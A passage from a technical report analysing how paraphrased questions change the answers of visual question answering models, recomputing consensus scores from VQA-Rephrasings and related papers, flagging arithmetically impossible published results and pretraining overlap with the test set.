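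Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan (2022), in *CARETS*, published results that show the size of this gap on another dataset. They used templates to write pairs of questions about the same image. In one pair, the first question asks for the colour of a bottle and offers white and blue as options, and the second asks which of the two the colour seems closer to. For each model, they report accuracy, the share of pairs with two correct answers, and the share of pairs with two identical answers, correct or not. Each question has only one correct answer, so doubling the difference between the first two figures gives the right/wrong flip rate. The table applies this to LXMERT, one of the pretrained transformers of 2019:

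| Question pairs | Text flips | Right/wrong flips | Switches between two wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing test, all questions | 16.2% | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| Rephrasing and word-order tests, yes/no questions | 10.7% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Same tests, two options named in the question | 29.2% | 25.0% | 4.2% |
| Same tests, three options named in the question | 31.6% | 21.8% | 9.8% |

In the rephrasing test, right/wrong scoring misses more than a quarter of the text flips. The gap between the two measures is smallest for yes/no questions, where a model that answers only "yes" or "no" has just one wrong answer available. LXMERT sometimes gave other answers, so the gap isn't zero. With three options, a model can switch between two wrong answers, and the gap grows to almost ten points. *Towards Causal VQA* (Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, 2019) edited the image and kept the question, and 17–20%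 of the flips in that test were between two wrong answers.

VQA v2 questions are open-ended, and a typical model chooses from about 3,000 answers. Many questions also have several accepted answers, so a model can switch from one correct answer to another. The consensus score therefore probably misses a larger share of text flips than in *CARETS*, but checking this would require the model's actual answers.

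### How many groups are mixed

The earlier formulas for the share of groups with each number of right answers come from four equations. Let $p_c$ be the share of groups with exactly $c$ right answers. Each group contributes to CS(k) according to the share of its subsets that pass, so

$$\begin{aligned}
CS(4)&=p_4\\
CS(3)&=p_4+\tfrac14 p_3\\
CS(2)&=p_4+\tfrac12 p_3+\tfrac16 p_2\\
CS(1)&=p_4+\tfrac34 p_3+\tfrac12 p_2+\tfrac14 p_1
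\end{aligned}$$

The first equation gives $p_4$ directly, substituting that into the second gives $p_3$, and so on. The table below shows the results for the same transformer. Its last column shows what the shares would be if each answer independently had a 67.58% chance of being right.

| Right answers in the group | Calculation | Share of groups | Share if answers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
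| 4 | 52.36 | 52.4% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 4 × (55.53 − 52.36) | 12.7% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 6 × (60.04 − 2 × 55.53 + 52.36) | 8.0% | 28.8% |
| 1 | 4 × (67.58 − 3 × 60.04 + 3 × 55.53 − 52.36) | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| 0 | remainder | 20.2% | 1.1% |

The three middle rows add up to 27.5%, so about 11,100 of the 40,504 groups are mixed. Because the published scores are rounded, each of the three shares could be off by less than 0.2 percentage points.

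The model had far fewer mixed groups than the 78% expected if its correctness on each wording were independent. For most questions, its answers were all right or all wrong across wordings. But wording still accounts for a good part of its errors, since about 38% of its wrong answers were to questions it answered correctly in at least one other wording.

The group rate of 27.5% and the pair rate of 15.1% are computed from the same answers. A mixed group with one or three right answers has three right/wrong flips among its six pairs, and a mixed group with two right answers has four. The share of mixed groups is therefore between 1.5 and 2 times the right/wrong flip rate, so it can be estimated when a paper reports only CS(1) and CS(2). A group rate from one paper will also look worse than a pair rate from another even if the models are equally stable.

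The drop from CS(1) to CS(4) is the share of all answers that are right but belong to a group with at least one wrong answer. It is not a flip rate, although here it is 15.2 points, which by coincidence is almost the same as the right/wrong flip rate.

### Flips found by searching for them

A year before VQA-Rephrasings, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) directly measured flips on a VQA model in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*. They wanted to find simple rewordings that made a model fail, so that its developers could fix it. The model they tested was a multiple-choice system for Visual7W, a dataset with four possible answers to each question. The training questions all began with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how".

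The search started from questions that the model answered correctly:

1. A program translated each question into Portuguese and French and back into English, which produced many paraphrases. It tried them on the model until the answer changed or the remaining paraphrases were too far from the original in meaning.
2. It turned each successful change into general replacement rules, such as "replace 'What' with 'Which' before a noun".
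3. It dropped rules that too often changed the meaning, according to an automatic score.
4. From the rest, it chose a small set that changed as many answers as possible with little overlap.
5. People then accepted or rejected each rule.

Four rules that most of the human judges accepted had these effects:

| Rule | Example after the change | Answer before → after | Right answers that became wrong |
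|---|---|---|---|
| "What" → "Which" before a noun | "Which kind of floor is it?" | Wood → marble | 3.9% |
| Contract the verb after "what" or "who" | "What's been cut?" | Cake → pizza | 3.3% |
| "color" → "colour" | "What colour is the tray?" | Pink → green | 2.2% |
| Contract "is" after "where" or "how" | "Where's the jet?" | Sky → airport | 2.1% |

Together, the four rules flipped more than 10% of the answers. Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write up to ten rules each, and immediately showed them how many mistakes each rule caused. Their rules flipped 3.0% of the correct answers on average. The same people accepted an average of only 8.69 of the 20 machine-found rules, but those flipped 14.2%, and both sets together flipped 15.7%. One rule that people rejected replaced "are" with "is", which led to questions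 such as "Where is the water bottles".

The 14.2% can't be compared with the transformer's 15.1%, though the figures are close, because the rules were chosen for making this particular model fail. The people who wrote the questions in VQA-Rephrasings saw an original question and its answer, and no model influenced which wordings went into the dataset. Faghih and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast their own paraphrases with changes "designed to induce failure".

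A search can produce a high flip rate even if each rewording rarely changes an answer. If each of ten rewordings had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, at least one would change it for about 40% of questions. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar effect when they searched for a separate rewording for each question instead of a general rule. Crowd workers with ten attempts per question found a rewording that kept the meaning and changed the answer in 34% of cases, and a program did so in 36%. When workers picked the best of the program's top five suggestions, the figure rose to 45%. The model was the same throughout, so the differences come from the search.

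The two figures also have different denominators. Ribeiro and colleagues counted only right answers that became wrong, as a share of all right answers, so the transformer's closest equivalent is the 11.2% calculated above, not the 15.1%. A rule also affects only questions that contain its pattern. Changing "color" to "colour" cannot flip the answer to a question without "color", whereas every group in VQA-Rephrasings has three new wordings. This lowers the rule-based figure, while the search raises it, and the published numbers are not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

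The search is good at finding specific faults that developers can correct. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the four rules to the training questions and retrained the model on the enlarged set. The share of right answers that the rules could flip fell from 12.6% to 1.4%, while the error rate on ordinary validation questions changed little (44.4% before, 45.7% after). The retrained model had learned to handle those four changes, but the test did not cover other rewordings, such as "What altitude is the plane flying at?" for "How high is the plane in the sky?"

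## What the models of 2017 and 2018 lost on rephrased questions

A search for damaging rewordings targets one model's weaknesses, so its results are of little use for comparing that model with others. Shah and colleagues trained MUTAN, BUTD, Pythia and BAN on only the training split of VQA v2, then gave all four the same 162,016 questions.

Shah and colleagues say in the supplement that they kept the default settings of each model's public implementation, so they did not always test the strongest version. Their Pythia lacked the second set of image features, from a network called ResNet, that the winning entry of 2018 had used. They trained BAN without extra data from Visual Genome, a large collection of annotated images. After training on both splits, MUTAN scored 63.20% on test-dev, BUTD 66.25%, Pythia 68.43% and BAN 69.64%.

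The full results on VQA-Rephrasings are below, in per cent. "CC" marks models that Shah and colleagues trained with their own method, cycle-consistency.

| Model | ORI | REP | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 59.08 | 46.87 | 56.68 | 43.63 | 38.94 | 32.76 |
| BUTD | 61.51 | 51.22 | 60.55 | 46.96 | 40.54 | 34.47 |
| BUTD + CC | 62.44 | 52.58 | 61.66 | 50.79 | 44.68 | 42.55 |
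| Pythia | 64.08 | 54.20 | 63.43 | 52.03 | 45.94 | 39.49 |
| Pythia + CC | 64.52 | 55.65 | 64.36 | 55.45 | 50.92 | 44.30 |
| BAN | 64.97 | 55.87 | 64.88 | 53.08 | 47.45 | 39.87 |
| BAN + CC | 65.87 | 56.59 | 65.77 | 56.94 | 51.76 | 48.18 |

ORI is the mean VQA accuracy on the original questions, and REP is the mean on the rephrasings.

### The loss in accuracy

Accuracy fell from the original questions (ORI) to the rephrasings (REP) by 12.2 points for MUTAN, 10.3 for BUTD, 9.9 for Pythia and 9.1 for BAN. The models that did better on the original questions lost less. BAN beat MUTAN by 5.9 points on the originals, but it scored lower on the rephrasings (55.87%) than MUTAN did on the originals (59.08%).

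The accuracy gap also sets a minimum for how often the answers changed. The accuracies on an original question and its rephrasing can differ only if the answers differ, and never by more than 1. BAN must therefore have given different answers in at least 9.1% of all pairs of an original and one of its rephrasings, and MUTAN in at least 12.2%. The true rates are probably much higher, because some changes raise accuracy and many leave it unchanged.

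ORI, the accuracy on the original questions, is the right baseline for REP, the accuracy on their rephrasings. The paper also reports accuracy on the whole validation split, but ORI is lower than that by 2.0 points for MUTAN, 3.5 for BUTD, 1.7 for Pythia and 1.1 for BAN. Subtracting REP from the validation accuracy would therefore give a loss of 13.8 points for BUTD instead of 10.3. ORI and the validation accuracy should be about the same, because the original questions are a random sample from the split. With more than 40,000 questions, chance explains only about half a point of difference. Drawing one question per image gives less weight to images with many questions, which could lower every model's score a little, but it is unlikely to affect BUTD three times as much as BAN. The two sets of figures may come from different training runs.

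BAN lost at least five times as much accuracy on human rephrasings as on questions reworded by a program. *Learning from Lexical Perturbations for Consistent Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested BAN on validation questions altered by rule, for example by turning "is displayed behind the TV" into "appears behind the TV". Accuracy fell from 66.3% to 64.5% when the rules replaced words with synonyms, and from 56.7% to 56.3% when they replaced phrases with equivalent ones. This BAN scored 66.1% on the full validation split, almost the same as the 66.04% that Shah and colleagues report, so the two tests probably used models of very similar quality.

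Whitehead and colleagues point out that a human rewording can change vocabulary and sentence structure at once, and may bring in common-sense knowledge. That makes it harder to tell which change caused an error. A person who rewrites a whole question has more chances to alter its meaning than a program that swaps one word, so part of BAN's larger loss may come from faulty rephrasings.

### The loss in consensus

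From CS(1) to CS(4), the consensus score fell by 23.9 points for MUTAN, 26.1 for BUTD, 23.9 for Pythia and 25.0 for BAN. These losses are more than twice the drop in accuracy for BUTD, Pythia and BAN, and almost twice the drop for MUTAN. Under CS(4), a single wrong answer fails a whole group, so the larger losses do not mean that the consensus score detects more errors.

CS(4) and VQA accuracy use different scales, so subtracting one from the other does not measure how much a model lost on rephrased questions. In their February 2019 preprint, Shah and colleagues wrote that Pythia's performance "is reduced to a consensus score of 39.49%". The conference version gives only the score. Kant and colleagues print CS(3) and CS(4) for these models next to the models' accuracy on the validation split, with no CS(1) in the main table, so a reader could easily take the accuracy as the starting point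 for the drop.

For Pythia, 64.08% (ORI) minus 39.49% is 24.6 points, close to the proper 23.9, but only because two differences happen to cancel out. ORI leaves out the rephrasings, and it gives rare answers partial credit where CS(1) gives them full credit. Pythia's mean accuracy over all four wordings is

$$\frac{64.08+3\times 54.20}{4}=56.67\%$$

so including the rephrasings lowers the figure by 7.4 points. Giving full credit then raises it by 6.8, to the 63.43% of CS(1). With another model or dataset, the two effects could be very different in size. Starting from Pythia's 68.43% on test-dev would be worse still. That gives a "loss" of 28.9 points, part of which comes from different test questions and more training data.

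### Four rows that cannot be right

The more serious problem with the consensus scores, noted earlier, is that those of MUTAN, BAN and both versions of Pythia do not fit the formula. The table shows the percentage of groups in which each model got four, three, two, one or no answers right. Neither Shah and colleagues nor Kant and colleagues print these percentages, so they were calculated for this report from the published scores. The last row repeats the percentages for Kant and colleagues' baseline transformer for comparison.

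| Model | Four right | Three | Two | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 32.8 | 24.7 | **−8.9** | 39.4 | 12.1 |
| BUTD | 34.5 | 24.3 | 2.1 | 27.3 | 11.9 |
| BUTD + CC | 42.6 | 8.5 | 23.9 | 3.1 | 21.9 |
| Pythia | 39.5 | 25.8 | **−2.2** | 22.7 | 14.2 |
| Pythia + CC | 44.3 | 26.5 | **−12.5** | 25.9 | 15.9 |
| BAN | 39.9 | 30.3 | **−11.7** | 32.5 | 9.0 |
| BAN + CC | 48.2 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 19.7 |
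| Transformer | 52.4 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 20.2 |

Rounding in the published scores can shift the share of groups with two right answers by at most 0.12 points, too little to explain even Pythia's −2.2%. The four rows therefore cannot be averages of the stated formula over complete groups of four.

The eleven versions of the transformer all pass the test, and the scores in the supplement by Kant and colleagues put this share between 7.4% and 8.0% for them. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) has consensus scores for BUTD and three variants. These four models also pass, with shares from 13.1% to 22.7%, but their results are weaker support because Chen and colleagues divided VQA-Rephrasings differently, to match a dataset whose common answers differ between training and testing.

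A row can pass the test and still be untrustworthy. According to BUTD's scores, 24.3% of the groups had three right answers and 27.3% had one, but only 2.1% had two. It is hard to see why a model would so rarely get exactly two right. After cycle-consistency training the pattern reverses: 23.9% of the groups had two right answers, 8.5% had three and 3.1% had one. Of the seven rows, only BAN + CC looks much like the transformer.

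The cause is unknown, but the error is more likely to be in CS(2), CS(3) or CS(4) than in CS(1), which seems to fit the accuracies. In every row, CS(1) is between 6.5 and 6.9 points higher than the mean accuracy over all four wordings, as one would expect from a score that gives full credit for rare answers. The difference is 6.76 points for each of MUTAN, BUTD and Pythia, a surprisingly close match for such different models.

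The columns do not show the share of groups with at least $k$ right answers, although the published table's caption could give that impression, since it describes CS(k) as non-zero only if at least $k$ rephrasings are answered correctly. If they did, the average of the four columns would equal the overall share of right answers. That share cannot be lower than the mean accuracy over all wordings, because it counts in full the answers that get only partial credit in the mean accuracy. But for BAN the four columns average 51.3%, while the mean accuracy is 58.1%. The other six rows have the same discrepancy.

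The scoring program may also have dropped some rephrasings. A group with only three questions has no subset of four, and if the program counted it as zero, CS(4) would come out too low. The project page by Shah and colleagues gives exactly three rephrasings per original, so the loss would have happened during scoring and should have affected every model. But BUTD + CC and BAN + CC fall by only 2.1 and 3.6 points from CS(3) to CS(4), while the other five rows fall by 6.1 to 7.6. Either the rows did not all come from the same calculation, or something else went wrong.

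How far off the scores are depends on which column is wrong. If BAN's CS(2) and CS(3) are correct, its CS(4) must be at least

$$2\times 47.45-53.08=41.82\%$$

which is about two points more than the published 39.87%. If 8% of BAN's groups had exactly two right answers, like the transformer's, CS(4) would be 43.2%. Even then BAN would lose almost 22 points between CS(1) and CS(4), so an error of this size would not overturn the finding that consensus drops sharply. It does rule out fine comparisons. Pythia and BAN, for example, are only 0.4 points apart on CS(4).

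The ORI and REP accuracies are calculated without groups or the consensus formula, so the anomaly does not affect them. They are the better evidence for what these four models lost on rephrased questions.

### Gains from cycle-consistency training

Cycle-consistency training joins a VQA model to the question generator mentioned earlier. The model first answers a question $Q$ about an image. The generator then receives the model's probabilities for the possible answers, the image features that the model had weighted, and some random noise, and writes a new question $Q'$. Finally, the model answers $Q'$. Training minimises the sum of three losses,

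$$L_{\text{total}}=L_F(A,A')+\lambda_G L_G(Q,Q')+\lambda_C L_{\text{cycle}}(A,A'')$$

where $A$ is the correct answer, $A'$ is the model's answer to $Q$, and $A''$ is its answer to $Q'$. The first loss penalises wrong answers to the original question, the second penalises generated questions that differ from the original, and the third penalises wrong answers to the generated question. Shah and colleagues set $\lambda_G$ to 1 and $\lambda_C$ to 0.5. A filter keeps a generated question only if the model answers it correctly or if its encoding is very similar to that of the original (a cosine similarity above 0.9). The third loss starts only after 5,500 training steps, since an untrained model and an untrained generator could otherwise satisfy each other with useless output.

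The training improved every score for all three models, but by very different amounts. The gains are in percentage points:

| Model | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) | ORI | REP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 1.1 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Pythia | 0.9 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| BAN | 0.9 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 8.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Accuracy on the rephrased questions improved only slightly, and part of that gain is unrelated to rewording, because the models also got better on the original questions. The gap between ORI and REP narrowed from 10.3 to 9.9 points for BUTD and from 9.9 to 8.9 for Pythia, but widened from 9.1 to 9.3 for BAN. Shah and colleagues report one figure per model and no range over several training runs, so differences this small could be partly due to chance.

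CS(4) can rise sharply even when accuracy hardly changes, if the right answers become concentrated in fewer groups. BUTD is the only model for which both rows pass the arithmetic test. Its scores imply that the share of groups with four right answers rose from 34.5% to 42.6%, and the share with none rose from 11.9% to 21.9%. If the scores are right, the training made BUTD more consistent in both its successes and its failures. Shah and colleagues discuss only the improvement. It would be unwise to rely on either change, because both BUTD rows show an odd pattern.

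The gains for Pythia and BAN are less certain. Both Pythia rows fail the test, so neither its score before the training nor its score after it is reliable. BAN passes after the training but fails before it. If the error is in its earlier CS(4), the gain is at most 6.4 points instead of 8.3, and about 5.0 if BAN had the transformer's share of groups with two right answers. All three models also gain similar amounts in CS(2) and CS(3), but BUTD and BAN gain much more than Pythia in CS(4). This difference is suspicious, and the most impressive results are in that column.

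Two smaller errors in the paper make a clerical mistake more plausible. In describing an experiment with Pythia, Shah and colleagues say the standard method improved the model by 8.08 points in CS(4) and 0.5 in VQA accuracy, but those are BUTD's gains, and Pythia's were 4.81 and 0.25. The experiment tested a generator that received the image features without the model's attention weights, and CS(4) rose by 3.58 points. They present this as less than half the usual gain, but it is about three quarters of Pythia's.

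The other error is in a test of whether models can recognise their own mistakes. For Pythia + CC, the paper lists a precision of 0.77, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 score of 0.77. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and those values give 0.79. This misprint understates the benefit of the training, so the errors do not all favour the new method.

Later work gives little evidence that the generated questions alone have a large effect. When Kant and colleagues added questions from the same generator to a transformer's training data, its CS(4) rose from 51.82% to 51.85%, while its accuracy on the validation split fell from 66.46% to 64.50%. After filtering, the generator supplied fewer than one distinct rewording per question on average, compared with 2.89 from back-translation. Their experiment differed from the original, which trained the generator alongside the model instead of using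 a fixed set of generated questions.

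## What pretrained models of 2019 and 2020 lost

BUTD, Pythia and BAN learned how people phrase questions mainly from the VQA training questions, which cover only a small part of ordinary language. The pretrained models that followed had already been trained on far more text, and often on captioned images. They scored much higher on VQA-Rephrasings, but they also scored higher on ordinary questions, so their better results on the rephrasings do not necessarily mean that rewording lowered their accuracy less.

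### Pretraining on text, and on images with text

Jolly and Kapoor (2020), in *Can Pre-training help VQA with Lexical Variations?*, trained five models on the training split of VQA v2 and tested them on the original questions (ORI) and the rephrasings (REP).

Two of the models were versions of BUTD, one with the usual GRU as its question encoder and the other with Sentence-BERT (SBERT). BERT is a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text, and SBERT is BERT trained further to give sentences of similar meaning similar vectors. The other three models were copies of LXMERT that differed in their starting weights. One started from random weights, and one had BERT's weights in its language encoder and random weights elsewhere. The third started from the weights that LXMERT's developers had released after pretraining it on images and text, except for a new final answer layer.

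| Model | ORI | REP | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD with a GRU | 63.13 | 54.27 | 8.86 |
| BUTD with SBERT | 62.50 | 57.21 | 5.29 |
| LXMERT, random weights | 63.86 | 54.79 | 9.07 |
| LXMERT, BERT weights | 64.86 | 58.21 | 6.65 |
| LXMERT, fully pretrained | 73.61 | 66.27 | 7.34 |

The transformer design made little difference by itself. When trained from random weights, LXMERT scored only half a point higher than BUTD on the rephrasings, and its score fell slightly more because of the rewording.

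Text pretraining narrowed the gap between accuracy on the original questions and accuracy on the rephrasings. SBERT raised BUTD's accuracy on the rephrasings by 2.9 points, while its accuracy on the originals fell by 0.6. BERT's weights raised LXMERT's accuracy by 3.4 points on the rephrasings and 1.0 on the originals.

The fully pretrained LXMERT scored 8.8 points higher than the BERT version on the original questions and 8.1 points higher on the rephrasings, so the gap between the two sets grew slightly. As a share of the score on the original questions, the drop was about the same, at 10.3% for the BERT version and 10.0% for the fully pretrained one. Compared with the random start, full pretraining added 9.8 points on the original questions and 11.5 on the rephrasings, which made the model much more accurate but only a little less sensitive to wording.

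The losses also depended on the type of answer. BUTD with a GRU lost 5.5 points on yes/no questions, 8.5 on questions answered with a number, and 11.5 on the rest. With SBERT, it lost 4.0, 4.3 and 6.5. Accuracy probably falls least on yes/no questions because a model that misreads one still has a good chance of guessing the answer. Full pretraining helped most with numbers, where LXMERT's accuracy on the rephrasings rose from 33.86% to 50.63%. Jolly and Kapoor had no explanation for this and left it to future work.

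They report improvements as percentages of the earlier score, which look larger than the gains in points. Their 20.95% gain for LXMERT on the rephrasings is the same 11.5 points. They note that BUTD with SBERT slightly outperformed BAN with cycle-consistency training (57.21% against 56.59%), but they started from a stronger BUTD. It scored 3.1 points more on the rephrasings than the BUTD of Shah and colleagues, which is about as much as SBERT added.

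### The overlap between LXMERT's pretraining and the test

The last row of the table has a more serious problem. One of LXMERT's five pretraining tasks was answering questions about images, and its developers, Tan and Bansal, write in *LXMERT* that they used questions from both the training and validation splits of VQA v2. They list 658,000 VQA questions, which matches the combined size of the two splits (658,111).

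Tan and Bansal pretrained LXMERT on all but 5,000 of COCO's validation images. VQA-Rephrasings has one group for each of the 40,504 validation images, so the pretraining data included the original question and its answer for about 35,500 groups, or 88% of them. The question-answering task ran for ten passes over the data. About half the time, the program swapped in a sentence from another image and skipped the answer, so LXMERT was trained to answer each question about five times.

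Jolly and Kapoor write that they used no part of the validation split for training or fine-tuning, to keep the results fair. That is true of their own training, but the weights they downloaded had already been pretrained on those questions. Li and colleagues left LXMERT out of three robustness tests because its pretraining had used VQA v2 validation data, but they still tested it on VQA-Rephrasings, where the same objection applies.

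The 5,000 images that Tan and Bansal held out give an idea of how much the overlap helped. LXMERT scored 69.9% on questions about these images. Jolly and Kapoor fine-tuned it on less data, yet it scored 73.61% on the original questions in VQA-Rephrasings. Compared with starting from BERT's weights, full pretraining raised the score by 4.4 points on the held-out images and by 8.8 points in Jolly and Kapoor's tests. Pretraining may have helped more in their tests because they had fewer questions for fine-tuning, but the overlap probably accounts for much of the difference.

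UNITER's pretraining, unlike LXMERT's, did not include VQA questions. On test-dev, whose questions neither model had trained on, Li and colleagues list LXMERT at 72.31% and the smaller version of UNITER at 72.70%. On VQA-Rephrasings, LXMERT scored 67.20% and UNITER 64.56%.

These comparisons suggest that the overlap raised LXMERT's score on the original questions by around four points. It must have raised the score on the rephrasings too, since they have the same images and answers, but perhaps by less, because their wording was new. Both 73.61% and 66.27% are therefore probably too high, and the true gap may be smaller than 7.34 points. Testing LXMERT only on the groups whose images Tan and Bansal held out would settle this. There are about 5,000 such groups, with 15,000 rephrasings, and the list of images is public.

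### UNITER, VILLA and MANGO

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of UNITER, a 12-layer base model and a 24-layer large model, on the VQA v2 training split. They also tested two forms of adversarial training, which adds noise to the numbers that represent words and image regions. The noise is chosen to make the model fail, and the model is trained to answer correctly despite it.

VILLA, an earlier method, calculates new noise for each batch in several steps, during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' method, MANGO, trains a small network to generate the noise, which made training 25% faster in their comparison. MANGO also randomly blanks out some image regions and inserts placeholder words into the questions, so the model trains on questions of more varied length.

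| Accuracy on VQA-Rephrasings | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|
| UNITER | 64.56 | 67.64 |
| VILLA | 65.35 | 68.16 |
| MANGO | 65.80 | 68.33 |
| MANGO with VILLA's pretraining | 65.91 | 68.27 |

Li and colleagues report that MANGO improved on the best previous result by 11.74 points, from 56.59% to 68.33%, but the two figures cover different questions. BAN with cycle-consistency training scored 56.59% on the rephrasings alone, while Li and colleagues' own figures also include the original questions, which are easier. They describe their data as containing 162,000 questions, which is the size of the full dataset.

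The consensus scores confirm this. CS(1) always covers all four wordings, and it is 6.7 to 6.9 points above the accuracy for all eight models in the table. In Shah and colleagues' results, it exceeds the mean accuracy over all four wordings by almost the same amount. If the new accuracies covered only the rephrasings, the difference should be larger, for example 9.2 points for BAN with cycle-consistency training.

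The right figure for comparison is BAN's mean accuracy over all four wordings:

$$\frac{65.87+3\times 56.59}{4}=58.91\%$$

This reduces MANGO's lead from 11.7 to 9.4 points and base UNITER's from 8.0 to 5.7. The improvement is still large, but about a fifth of MANGO's published gain comes from the mismatch.

Li and colleagues do not give separate accuracies for the originals and the rephrasings. Their appendix does list accuracy on the whole VQA v2 validation split, at 70.34% for the base UNITER and 72.60% for the large one. If the original questions were as easy as the rest of the split, the rephrasings would have come out at

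$$\frac{4\times 64.56-70.34}{3}\approx 62.6\%$$

for the base model and 66.0% for the large one. The losses would then be 7.7 and 6.6 points. In the 2019 results, the original questions were somewhat harder than the full split, and each point of such a difference would reduce the estimated loss by 1.3 points. UNITER therefore probably lost no more than BUTD with a GRU did, and perhaps a good deal less.

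A larger model helped more than adversarial training. Going from the base to the large UNITER added 3.1 points, while adversarial training with MANGO added 1.2 points to the base model and 0.7 to the large one. When Li and colleagues applied MANGO's noise and blanking only to the image, the base model's score rose from 64.56% to 65.51%, about three quarters of the full gain. Disturbing the image cannot teach a model that two wordings mean the same thing, so much of MANGO's gain was probably in general accuracy.

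UNITER's pretraining also overlaps with the test, though less than LXMERT's. Its developers used only images paired with captions and, according to *UNITER*, excluded the validation and test images of later tasks. But they can't have excluded all of those images for VQA v2, because they pretrained on about 106,000 COCO images and COCO's training split has only 82,783. At least 23,000 must have come from the validation split that VQA-Rephrasings uses. The captions may have helped UNITER recognise what was in those images, but they contain neither the test questions nor their answer labels, so they should have helped about equally with every wording.

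### Back-translation and contrastive training

Kant and colleagues used a smaller transformer of the same general type as UNITER. It had six layers and was not pretrained on captioned images. Only its question encoder, a three-layer BERT, was pretrained.

This model seems to have been more consistent than BAN with cycle-consistency training, but not more accurate. Its CS(4) was 51.82%, against 48.18% for BAN, and its accuracy on the VQA v2 validation split was 66.46%, against 66.77%. BAN's CS(4) comes from the 2019 table in which several other rows are impossible, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain. Kant and colleagues did not test their model without BERT's weights, but Jolly and Kapoor's results suggest that those weights mattered more than the transformer design.

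Kant and colleagues then added reworded training questions, made by back-translation with 88 pairs of translation models. This expanded the training set to about 1.6 million questions, but CS(4) rose by only half a point, to 52.36%, and validation accuracy fell slightly, to 66.31%. They argue that ordinary training wastes the extra data because it treats every question separately, without indicating which questions are rewordings of each other.

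Contrastive training supplies that information. For each image and question, the model produces a joint vector, and a small extra network turns it into a shorter vector $z$. The training then pulls some of these vectors together and pushes others apart. For example $i$ in a batch, the loss is

$$L_i=-\frac{1}{\sum_p \alpha_{ip}}\sum_p \alpha_{ip}\log\frac{\exp(\Phi(z_i,z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(\Phi(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

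- $p$ runs over the other examples in the batch that have the same answer as $i$, including its rewordings.
- $k$ runs over all the other examples in the batch.
- $\Phi$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity count.
- $\alpha_{ip}$ is 20 if $p$ is a rewording of $i$, and 1 if it only has the same answer.

The loss is small when examples with the same answer have similar vectors and the rest do not. The higher weight makes it especially costly to separate a question from its rewordings. (Kant and colleagues print $z_p$ in the denominator as well. This must be a slip, since the fraction would then be the same whatever the model did.)

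They also chose which examples to push apart, all with different answers from the reference question. Half were random, a quarter were other questions about the same image, and a quarter were similar questions about other images. The last two kinds, which are harder, prevent the model from relying on the image or the question alone. Every fourth training step used the contrastive loss, and the rest used the ordinary loss for choosing an answer. After training, they discarded the extra network.

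With this method, CS(4) reached 53.99% and validation accuracy 66.98%. Giving rewordings no extra weight lowered CS(4) to 53.36%, and pushing apart only randomly chosen examples lowered it to 53.42%. The order of training had a larger effect. When Kant and colleagues completed the contrastive training before training the model to answer, CS(4) was only 49.20%, below the score with ordinary training. The contrastive model used batches twice as large as those in ordinary training, so the comparison between the two is not perfectly controlled.

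Part of the gain in CS(4) again comes from higher accuracy. CS(4) rose by 1.6 points, but CS(1), which does not depend on agreement between wordings, also rose, by 1.0. The table lists these results alongside those of Li and colleagues. The last column is CS(4) divided by CS(1), the chance that a model that answers one wording correctly also answers three others correctly.

| Model | CS(1) | CS(4) | Right/wrong flip rate | Other three also right |
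|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAN, cycle-consistency | 65.77 | 48.18 | 17.7% | 73% |
| Kant and colleagues, back-translation | 67.58 | 52.36 | 15.1% | 77% |
| Kant and colleagues, contrastive | 68.62 | 53.99 | 14.4% | 79% |
| UNITER base | 71.29 | 56.31 | 14.7% | 79% |
| VILLA base | 72.18 | 57.93 | 13.8% | 80% |
| MANGO base | 72.66 | 58.95 | 13.3% | 81% |
| UNITER large | 74.44 | 60.86 | 13.0% | 82% |
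| VILLA large | 74.93 | 61.61 | 12.6% | 82% |
| MANGO large | 75.20 | 62.58 | 12.0% | 83% |

Li and colleagues' scores are possible under the consensus formula. They imply that between 6.2% and 7.8% of the groups have exactly two right answers. This is close to the share for Kant and colleagues' models, so the two teams probably calculated the score the same way.

The base UNITER has a CS(4) 2.3 points higher than the contrastive model, but its right/wrong flip rate is no lower. It answers more questions correctly, but its answers are about as sensitive to wording as the contrastive model's. The large models improve on both counts, but the best of them, MANGO, still got some wordings right and others wrong in about 22% of the groups, or nearly 8,900 questions.

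### Current models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find that rewording changes the answers of vision-language models, though they use other data and measures. Quan, Guinaudeau and Satoh (2026), in *Évaluation de la cohérence des modèles vision-langage*, the French version of a 2025 conference paper, tested two somewhat older models, LLaVA and MM-CoT, on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, some of which have no image. They had GPT-3.5 reword each question in five ways, which changed LLaVA's answer in 12.52% of cases and MM-CoT's in 8.23%. The rate can be much higher in medicine. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), a medical model with an accuracy of 78.7% changed its answer on 74% of the items from PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays, and targeted fine-tuning reduced this to 13%. According to *Consistent but Dangerous*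 (2026), medical studies usually count a question as changed if any rewording changes the answer, which gives higher figures than counting pairs of wordings separately. A low rate can also be misleading. The same paper compares five configurations of medical models on two chest X-ray datasets, and those that changed their answers least often after rewording were the most likely to give the same answer without the image.

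## Why a rewording changes a model's answer

In a model like BUTD, a new wording affects the answer only through the question encoder, whose output influences both the attention weights and the final scores. The answer changes only if another candidate gets the highest score. Researchers have measured at each of these points, but rarely on the same model, and few of the measurements establish a cause.

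### The question encoder

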